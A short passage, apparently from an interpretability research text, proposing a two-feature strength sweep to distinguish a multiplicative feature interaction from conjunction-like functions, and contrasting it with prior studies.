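A similar sweep over feature strengths could distinguish a product from a conjunction. Researchers could set each of two features to zero, half strength and full strength, and measure the output for all nine combinations, which form a grid of four small squares. The mixed difference would be the same in every square for a product, but not for min(x, y) or ReLU(x + y − 1). Kamath and colleagues varied the strength of features on one side of a pair, Luger and colleagues swapped one category for another, and Ma and colleagues mostly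 removed features completely. None of them varied the strengths of two features independently.
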